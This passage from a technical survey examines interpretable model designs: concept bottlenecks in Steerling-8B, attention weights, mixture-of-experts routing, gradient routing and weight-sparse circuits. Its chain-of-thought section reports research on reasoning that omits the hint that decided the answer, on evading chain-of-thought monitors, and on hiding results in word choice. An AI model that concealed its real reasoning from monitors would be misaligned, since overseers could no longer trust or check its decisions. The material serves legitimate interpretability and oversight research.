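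For that earlier stretch, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token affects a logit. It moves gradually from the mask token's vector to the real token's and adds up the gradients along the way. Training includes both endpoints but no blends of the two, so their argument that the model has been trained on the states along this path holds only for the endpoints.

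### How much the named concepts supply

Guide Labs measures coverage with a figure called concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Suppose the model writes "risk" and the next most likely token was "reward". The figures are invented.

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "risk" | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of that logit | 35% | 57% | 8% | 100% |
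| Logit for "reward" | 2.0 | 3.3 | −0.4 | 4.9 |
| Lead of "risk" over "reward" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The concept contribution for "risk" is 5.5 / 6.0, or 92%. Named concepts supply 35 percentage points of this and units without a description supply the other 57, so someone tracing the decision to design intent can account for only 35% of it.

Steerling-8B's average concept contribution is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The metric combines known and unknown concepts, so the share from named concepts is at most 87.6%. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, and the logit formula has separate terms for known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual, so anyone who relies on the model can and should calculate all three shares for the texts that matter to them.

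Even the separate shares can mislead, because the model's choice depends on the differences between logits. In the example, the logit for "risk" is 1.1 higher than the logit for "reward", and 0.9 of that comes from the residual. A reviewer who asks why the model wrote "risk" instead of "reward" needs that row of the table, because the 92% wrongly suggests that the concepts account for most of the difference. Using absolute values also distorts the shares. If the terms were 3, −3 and 1, the concept contribution would be 86%, although the concepts cancel out and the whole logit equals the residual.

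Better evidence that the residual matters little comes from Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), which reports that removing it from the trained model only slightly affected results on several benchmarks. This seems at odds with keeping the residual, though removing it from a finished model is a different test from training one without it. The result also doesn't show how much the model relies on known concepts and how much on unknown ones.

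Madsen and colleagues report three other metrics, and compare each with a forecast from smaller models.

| Metric | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.770 |

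For the last metric, a language model judges whether the tokens that a concept's embedding makes more likely fit the concept's name. This tests how the concept affects the output, but not what activates the concept.

The low concept loss means little because, as with concept accuracy on images, nearly all the concepts are absent from any one example. In Guide Labs' test of its labelling model, chunks received about eight labels each. At that rate, a module that gave every concept the same tiny score on every text would also have a loss of about 0.002. The release announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

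All four metrics improved with more computation in the smaller models, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that their models become easier to understand as they grow. In Steerling-8B, however, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining, the main training stage, and then slipped. The independence loss rose sharply in the final third, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to a schedule that hid too many tokens while also supplying fewer correct concepts.

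### Steering the model

Setting the score for "Risk and Danger" from 0.7 to 0, with the residual fixed, lowers the logit for "risk" by exactly 2.1. But Madsen and colleagues mostly steer by adding the concept's embedding, scaled to a chosen strength, to the transformer's internal vectors at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The later layers process the altered vectors, and the module then computes new scores for all the concepts, so the original split does not necessarily predict the effect.

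They tested this with 72 random concepts on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from near the end of pretraining. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality, and the combined score is their harmonic mean.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
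| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. Madsen and colleagues say the checkpoint could not be steered reliably, and they attribute this to its not having been steered during training. The finished model was trained further, so these scores don't describe it. But the checkpoint already had an exact split, so such a split doesn't guarantee good control.

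Suppressing a concept can also have effects that the concept's name doesn't suggest. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "ISBN" and "Publisher" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only from the tokens that the concept makes more likely.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes to fix harmful outputs by finding the responsible concepts and suppressing them. Basu and colleagues tried something similar on a medical task. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and it detected 51 of these. Of the 132 hazards a physician had written for the test, it detected 47 and missed 85. For each case, Basu and colleagues then overrode the 20 concepts whose scores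 differed most between detected and missed hazards.

| Change | Missed hazards it corrected (of 85) | Correct detections it lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Chosen concepts set to high but normal scores | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

The chosen concepts did no better than random ones (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues attribute this to the scores, 99.92% of which were below 0.01, and conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing. That inference is weak because most concepts should be inactive on any one text, and the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is still about 27 per case. It is more damaging that the chosen concepts had an average score of 0.053 on caught hazards and 0.051 on missed ones, because a reviewer could hardly have used those scores to tell a success from a failure.

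The test has other limits. Guide Labs had released only a base model, without training to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues asked it to act as a triage assistant. They scored its answers by searching for phrases such as "call 911", and they drew the original answers at random from the model's probabilities, so some might have changed on a second run even without an edit. One study of one task can't show that steering fails in general, but anyone hoping to correct a fault by editing a plausibly named concept would still need to try the edit on that fault and compare it with random edits before relying on it.

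### Similar training text

Steerling-8B can also display training passages beside an output. When it advised someone not to put all their savings into one stock, it showed three passages about investment risk, each with a similarity of 0.96. To find them, a small network converts the model's vector for the output into the format of a separate embedding model, and software searches an index of 11 billion chunks for the nearest matches.

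Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not influence. A passage can resemble the output without having changed the weights much, and the model might have learned to give cautious advice from passages that have nothing to do with stocks. Their definition requires the model's own representation, but another model produced the vectors in the index, so the matches also depend on how well the small network converts between the two models' representations.

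Guide Labs words its announcements less carefully. In February, the company wrote that training data "drove" the output, and *Alignment Without Retraining* refers to documents that "shaped" it. In a trace, the training passages belong under "similar text", because the method does not show that the output came from them.

### What the concept module costs

For a fixed list of concepts, the module grows much more slowly than the transformer. It makes up about 89% of the parameters when the transformer has 10 million, and about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models.

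To measure the module's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it. Each tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by about 13% for ordinary next-token models and 15% for those with the module. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. They describe the added loss as a small, fixed offset, but the gap between curves with different slopes can't be constant. They suspect that the smallest concept models did badly because the module took up most of their parameters, which would exaggerate the later improvement. That is plausible, and it means the experiments are better evidence that the added loss doesn't grow than they are for any particular estimate of its size. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the forecast of 2.61.

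Guide Labs also compared the finished model with six older models of similar size on seven benchmarks. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, has its own column because including it changes the ranking.

| Model | Training computation | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
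| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, close to the 10% that Guide Labs claims. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, and it had an extra stage of training with more code and mathematics. LLaDA, another diffusion model, used about as much computation as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek and scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. Because the models differ in their data as well as their design, we can't tell from the table how much the concept module lowers Steerling-8B's score. The table does show that a language model with a large concept layer can be useful, which was far from obvious a few years ago.

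### CB-LLM and Backpack models

CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also combines named concepts with an unnamed channel. Gao and colleagues explain that it keeps them apart through adversarial training, in which one component is trained to recover the concepts from the unnamed channel and the model is trained to make it fail. This targets leakage more directly than Steerling-8B's independence loss, although another method might still recover concept information that the component missed. Sun and colleagues report that their text classifiers are about as accurate as ordinary ones, and sometimes more accurate. Their concept lists are short and task-specific. Guide Labs considers them far too narrow for a general model, but a narrow list is easier to compare with a written requirement.

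Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, start from words. Every word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, which stay the same in every text. For "bank", one might favour "river" and another "loan". The model adds up the sense vectors of the words in the text, each with a weight of zero or more, and sends the total to the unembedding:

logit = sum of weight × (sense vector · w)

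If the "loan" sense has a weight of 0.5 and its dot product with the output weights for "money" is 4, it adds 2 to the logit for "money". The contributions of all the senses add up to the whole logit. Each sense raises the logits of the same tokens in every text, so an engineer needs to list those tokens only once. Hewitt and colleagues' model had 170 million parameters and matched the loss of GPT-2 small, an ordinary transformer with 124 million.

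Nobody names the senses in advance, though, so an engineer has to work out what each one means and compare it with the requirement. An ordinary transformer also computes the weights from the whole text. The sum shows exactly how much the "loan" sense contributed to "money", but not why the transformer gave it a weight of 0.5.

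## Reading the route: attention, experts and modules

The weights in a Backpack model record which word senses went into an output. Other architectures similarly record which words a network attended to, which subnetworks processed a token, or what reasoning a model wrote before it answered. Engineers can log this route exactly, but it explains a decision only if they know what each part of it does and if changing those parts would have changed the decision.

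### Attention weights

Before transformers replaced them, many text classifiers had a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether that layer's shares show which words a decision depended on. In their classifiers, an encoder turns the words into vectors h₁ to h_T, and softmax turns a score for each vector into a share, α. Then

output = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T))

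where θ is a list of learned weights and σ converts the total into a probability. Word t therefore adds αₜ × (θ · hₜ) to the total. Suppose "film" has a share of 0.6 and θ · h is −0.1, while "waste" has a share of 0.3 and θ · h is −4. "Film" contributes −0.06 and "waste" −1.2, but a heatmap of the shares would highlight "film".

The encoder causes a second problem. Jain and Wallace mostly used an encoder that reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word can contain information about every other word. If "waste" pushes θ · h to −3 at every word, the total is −3 whatever the attention shares are.

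Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained the output, the attention shares should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, attention and gradients agreed at about 0.37 on the IMDb film reviews. Agreement was higher, at about 0.65, with a simpler encoder that treats each word separately.

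Different attention shares should also give a different output. Jain and Wallace searched for shares as unlike the originals as possible that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original shares highlighted "waste", while the replacement shares highlighted "was" and gave the same output. They found such replacements for many texts. The main exception was medical notes on patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes settle the diagnosis.

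Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the shares by hand, one text at a time, whereas a real model computes them with trained parameters. They therefore trained complete rival models to match the original's outputs while attending to different words:

loss = difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention

They then used the attention shares from both models to weight the words in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table gives F1 scores.

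| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original design with equal shares | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal shares | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, original's shares | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, rival's shares | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

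The original's shares were clearly better guides than the rival's on three of the four tasks, so training had not set them arbitrarily. But this shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, not that the original model depended on them. The rival for IMDb itself scored 0.905, even though its attention differed from the original's by 0.62 out of a possible 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such rivals should worry anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention. Jain and Wallace's warning still holds for tracing a decision.

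The paper's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It covers older recurrent networks, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training rivals did not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks.

Attention can be just as uninformative in language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a particular word. Where the model was most inclined to use that word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention share of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages could hide a single head that matters, and finding one requires tracing a whole circuit, including what each head passes on.

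### Routing tokens to experts

In a **mixture-of-experts** model, several small feedforward networks, called experts, replace the single feedforward network in a transformer layer. A router, usually one matrix, picks a few experts for each token. Designers adopted this arrangement to save computation, but Gao and colleagues say it also provides a clear and traceable pathway.

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router selects the top two. The figures are invented.

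| Expert | Router score | Share after softmax | Selected | Expert's effect on the logit for "fish" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | Yes | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | No | Not computed | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | No | Not computed | 0 |

The architecture guarantees that experts 3 and 4 add nothing at this token in this layer. They may still have influenced the answer, because attention can bring in their output at an earlier token. The router also gave expert 1 a larger share than expert 2, although expert 2 contributed eleven times as much. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) therefore measure an expert's activity by multiplying its share by the length of its output vector.

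The pathway is therefore traceable, but a log of which experts ran is useful only if somebody knows what those experts do. A layer of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts on each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations.

### What load balancing rewards

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training. Designers usually add a load-balancing loss, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write as

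loss = N × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_N p_N)

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and pᵢ is its average share. With two experts and one selected per token:

| Batch | Routing | f | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Everything to expert 1 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.8 |
| All code | Spread evenly | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Half code, half poetry | Code to expert 1, poetry to expert 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
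| Half code, half poetry | At random | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |

The first two rows show why balancing within small batches works against topic experts. Training software often computes the loss on a handful of texts at a time, and these may all be about one subject. The last two rows show that a mixed batch removes the penalty for specialising by topic but doesn't reward it, since random routing scores equally well.

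Qiu and colleagues found that when they balanced within small batches, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in their code or mathematics texts. When they balanced across the whole batch, many experts handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens, and one model's GSM8K score rose from 48.1 to 54.3. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances across the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3 adjusts the router's scores directly, which leaves experts even freer to specialise.

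That freedom needn't produce topics that people recognise. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that training may favour experts with several unrelated specialities. Genetics and contract law rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference, whereas closely related subjects would interfere with each other.

### What experts in trained models do

Early studies found experts that handled particular words. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that the router sent a given token to the same expert whatever the context. "Has" and "had", for example, both went to expert 30. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes a model with eight experts per layer, two of which run on each token. Its developers looked for experts that specialised by subject, but biology and philosophy texts used the experts in very similar proportions. They found some syntactic patterns, such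 as indentation in code going to the same experts.

Routing in more recent models depends more on context. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 sent words expressing doubt about its current approach, such as "probably", mostly to a small set of experts.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues say that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert, based on the 20 passages where the expert contributed most. A second language model then used the label to pick out passages that activated the expert, usually with an F1 score above 0.8.

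They also wrote new prompts from the labels. In most cases, the labelled expert was one of the eight largest contributors to the word it was supposed to promote. The model they tested, OLMoE, runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so nearly any selected expert would qualify. The labels still predict selection much better than chance. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was idle in 80% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a random expert. The test doesn't show that removing the expert would change the answer.

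Lasy and colleagues reached a different conclusion by trying to predict every routing decision. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one for a single-subject expert and about 16.6 for random features. Descriptions that combined several features predicted routing with a score of 0.49, while descriptions based on the tokens alone scored 0.30.

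The two findings may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues' labels come from the passages where an expert contributed most, so they could describe its strongest activity correctly but miss its unrelated activity on other passages. Such an omission would matter a great deal for a trace, because the decision under review may involve that other activity.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that two to five experts in a layer took up to 70.5% of the routing weight across nine subject areas. When they disabled these experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% for the layers they highlight. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with disabling other experts, so the result doesn't show that these experts matter more than others. They also recorded routing at the last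 token of each question by default. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, which could account for some of the agreement between subjects.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why routes are so hard to read. Because the router is a single matrix, tokens with similar internal vectors go to similar experts. Experts therefore reflect whatever similarities the model has learned, and nobody can read those directly either. When they ran written solutions to competition problems through three models, two authors' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts. One author's solutions to different problems overlapped about as much. (The authors were themselves language models.)

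The route can also change once a model starts writing. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model read them. The routes diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question, so a log that covered only the prompt would not show the difference.

### Designs for readable experts

Designers who want each task to have its own expert can add a training loss that rewards this. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares three training objectives. With the ordinary loss, each task was spread over many experts, with or without load balancing. Adding a task-routing loss sent most of each task to its own expert, with comparable accuracy. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025)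 compares a router built for readability with an ordinary one. When both were trained with the same recipe, their experts were about equally coherent, so the recipe mattered more than the router.

MONET, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes experts narrower by using far more of them. Each layer has 262,144, which the model assembles from two sets of 512 parts to save memory. The researchers identified the experts associated with a subject, a programming language or toxic text, and disabled them. The model got worse at the chosen subject or language, or wrote less toxic text, but largely kept its other abilities. This is good evidence that these groups of experts matter to those behaviours. But the researchers identified the groups after training, so intent can be traced to experts only from that point.

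MoE-X is designed to make the units inside each expert readable. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes a router that prioritises experts in which few units would be active. The model predicted text better than GPT-2, and its units were easier to interpret than the features of a sparse autoencoder. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the design would affect a current model's performance.

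Ordinary sparse routing may already provide some of this benefit. Across 12 models, Herbst and colleagues found that single units inside experts identified concepts, such as parts of speech, better than single units in standard feedforward layers, especially when few experts ran at a time. They probed each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, which probably made the task easier.

### Modules with assigned jobs

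**Neural module networks** assign the jobs before training. To check the sentence "There are two black dogs", such a network assembles a small program:

count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

Suppose the picture shows two black dogs and a white one. "Find" should give each dog a score of 1, "filter" should lower the white dog's score to 0, and "count" should return 2. But if "count" is a flexible learned layer, "find" could score the dogs 0.2, 0.2 and 0, "filter" could leave these scores unchanged, and "count" could learn to turn a total of 0.4 into 2. The answer and the program would both be correct, although none of the modules would have performed its intended operation.

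In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) looked for such failures in networks that answered questions about pictures and text. The networks performed well, but their modules' intermediate outputs often didn't match the tasks the modules were named for. Training had rewarded only the final answer, and the program's structure wasn't enough to make the modules perform those tasks.

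Subramanian and colleagues made three changes that helped considerably, with little loss of accuracy. They trained modules on examples with correct intermediate answers. They replaced the flexible "count" with a plain sum, which can't turn 0.4 into 2. They also gave each module only the words for its own step, because an encoder that had read the whole sentence could pass "black" to "find" as well. An engineer can apply the same measures to any named module, but still has to check the intermediate outputs afterwards.

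### Confining data to chosen parameters

**Gradient routing** assigns training data to parts of a network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each gradient by a mask that depends on the example:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

A developer who wants to keep knowledge of virology in a removable part of the network can label the virology texts and set their mask to 1 for that part and 0 elsewhere. Those texts then can't change any other weight. This creates the link between training examples and weights that Aravantinos and Diehl considered and rejected, but here the designer chooses it in advance.

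In one experiment, the network compressed pictures of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 trained one half of its internal vector, and 5 to 9 trained the other half. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4, so the two groups of digits had stayed separate. In small language models trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues sent stories about forests to extra units and then deleted those units. The models became worse at forest stories, and later training on a few such stories did not easily restore the ability.

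The mask controls which weights the labelled examples change, but the rest of the network can learn the same material from unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues found that imperfect labels often suffice anyway. They attribute this to the chosen part also responding to unlabelled examples of the topic, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version in *Beyond Data Filtering* by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was mostly in the assigned part, though only for a broad topic in a small model. The result doesn't show how that part uses what it has learned.

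### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reviewers can read it without special tools. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that for hard problems the computation has to pass through this written reasoning.

Within a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when a later token uses what the model computed at earlier tokens. However long the text is, a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers unless the model generates a token and takes it as input. If each layer can perform one step, a 100-layer model that needs 1,000 steps in sequence must make at least ten passes and carry its results between them in text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits.

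This argument doesn't apply to problems the model can solve within its layers, or to designs that feed back internal vectors instead of words. It also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the words as a reader would understand them. A model could, in principle, encode a result in its choice of synonyms.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. On some, the model usually gave the same answer, so the answer depended little on the written reasoning.

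Fluent reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that an expert favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, mentioned it only 25% and 39% of the time respectively.

These hints were easy to use without any written working. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints harder in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, so that the model had to calculate before it could use them. Its written reasoning then revealed the hint much more reliably. The models could learn to hide such reasoning, but only with substantial help, such as detailed human-written instructions. Written reasoning is therefore strongest as evidence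 when the model can't do the task without it. A reviewer can check this by asking the model for the answer alone.

Many decisions that need a trace are too simple to require written reasoning. A model can probably refuse a loan without writing anything first. If it cites recent late payments as the reason, a reviewer can delete them from the application and run it again. If the model still refuses, the late payments weren't necessary for the refusal, even if the explanation sounded sensible.

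## Following a decision through sparse weights

Deleting a stated reason and running the model again shows whether the reason mattered, but not which parts of the network used it. To trace a decision that far, an engineer has to follow numbers through individual weights, and each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe small language models, trained at OpenAI, in which nearly all of those connections are zero. (Leo Gao led this work. The survey of transparent designs cited earlier is by a different Gao.)

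### Training with most weights at zero

The models closely resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps half the weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the 0.2 and the 0.1 become zero. Training still computes a gradient for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if its next update is large enough to place it among the largest. The share of weights kept shrinks gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

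This constraint is called **weight sparsity**. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, because nearly all their weights are nonzero but most go unused on any one token. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* also distinguishes weight sparsity from activation sparsity, in which each unit is active only occasionally.

A zero weight passes nothing on, whatever the input, so a list of a neuron's nonzero weights is guaranteed to include all its direct connections. Gao and colleagues expected sparsity to simplify the computation too, because a neuron that can read and write only a few numbers can't easily spread one concept over hundreds of them. Researchers have to test whether it does, and what any neuron means.

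### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read through, so Gao and colleagues took one behaviour at a time and looked for the part of the model that carries it out. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, because adding to a set takes different code from adding to a string.

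They describe a circuit as a graph. A node is a neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a component reads or writes one number of the residual stream. They call each such number a channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a mask that is either 1 or 0. A node with mask 1 works normally. A node with mask 0 has its activation fixed at its average over the training text, an operation known as mean ablation. The model's weights stay as they are, and a second round of training adjusts only the masks, to reduce

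task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the software borrows the gradient of a smooth curve. The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

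Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary for their tasks. When they fixed every node outside a circuit at its average, the circuit still did the task. When they fixed the circuit's own nodes instead and left the rest of the model running, performance collapsed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, also describes the circuit that closes strings as both sufficient and necessary.

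### Closing a string

This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, which is double in `print("hello world` and single in `print('hello world`. In this model, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form one token, either `("` or `('`.

Two neurons in the first feedforward layer read the embedding of that token. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one. Each writes its result to its own channel of the residual stream.

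Much later, an attention head in layer 10 reads both channels. It uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head gives most of its attention to whichever token has a large key, which is the opening mark. It copies the type from there to the last position, where a positive number favours the double mark and a negative one the single mark. With a query of 5 and other invented figures, the head computes:

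| Token | Quote detector (key) | Score | Attention share | Quote type (value) | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 1 | 5 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.98 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

If the string had opened with a single mark, the type would be −1 and the head would write −0.98.

This is about as good as a trace through a trained network currently gets. A designer could write the requirement "close a string with the mark that opened it", and an engineer could point to the nine weights that do so and explain what each unit along the way does. Gao and colleagues also checked parts of the account outside the task. Holding the query constant on all kinds of training text raised the model's loss only about 18% as much as setting it to zero, so "constant" is a fair description. One channel that the head writes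 to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though they chose this channel as an especially clear example.

The trace doesn't cover strings like the one in `x = "hello"`, because all the strings in the task open directly after a bracket. The circuit also uses only nine of the 41 edges of the two neurons and the head's key and value channels, and the other 32 may do something else on other text. This is one of only three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand. They picked those three because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

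### Counting brackets

Another of the three circuits determines how to close a list. In Python, a flat list such as `[a, b]` ends with one bracket, and a list inside a list ends with two. The intended behaviour is simply to close as many lists as are open.

The model's embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up into an "open bracket detector". The head that contains this value channel has a query of almost zero, so it attends about equally to every token and averages the detector over the whole context. It writes this average to another channel, which serves as the model's estimate of nesting depth.

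A head in layer 4 turns the depth estimate into a yes or no. This head has an attention sink, a fixed score that takes attention away from the tokens but adds nothing to the head's output. If the estimate is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If the estimate is high, the tokens outscore the sink and the head writes a signal for two closing brackets.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (these figures are invented):

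| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 14 | 0.21 | Two brackets | One |

In the first two rows, the model appears to count nesting depth. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict the failures in the last two rows, then tested those predictions on the complete model. As predicted, it closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and these failures varied with the strength of the depth channel. A code comment containing unmatched brackets also made it close a flat list twice.

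This is the most useful result in the paper for someone tracing design intent. The model would have passed a test on short lists, and "it counts nesting depth" would have seemed a reasonable label for the depth channel. Following the weights showed that the channel holds an average, and from this the engineers could work out which inputs to try. The fault resembles the one in the valve network, whose unit for "sensors disagree" counted open sensors, but here nobody could have found it by listing all the inputs.

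Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. These errors are only weak evidence that dense models compute the same average, since many other mechanisms could get worse as lists get longer.

The diagram of the bracket circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they considered redundant, which have another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to make up for the loss. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide cases where one unit does several jobs. They call themselves "reasonably confident" of this account, compared with "confident" for the strings.

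### Circuits the model does not use

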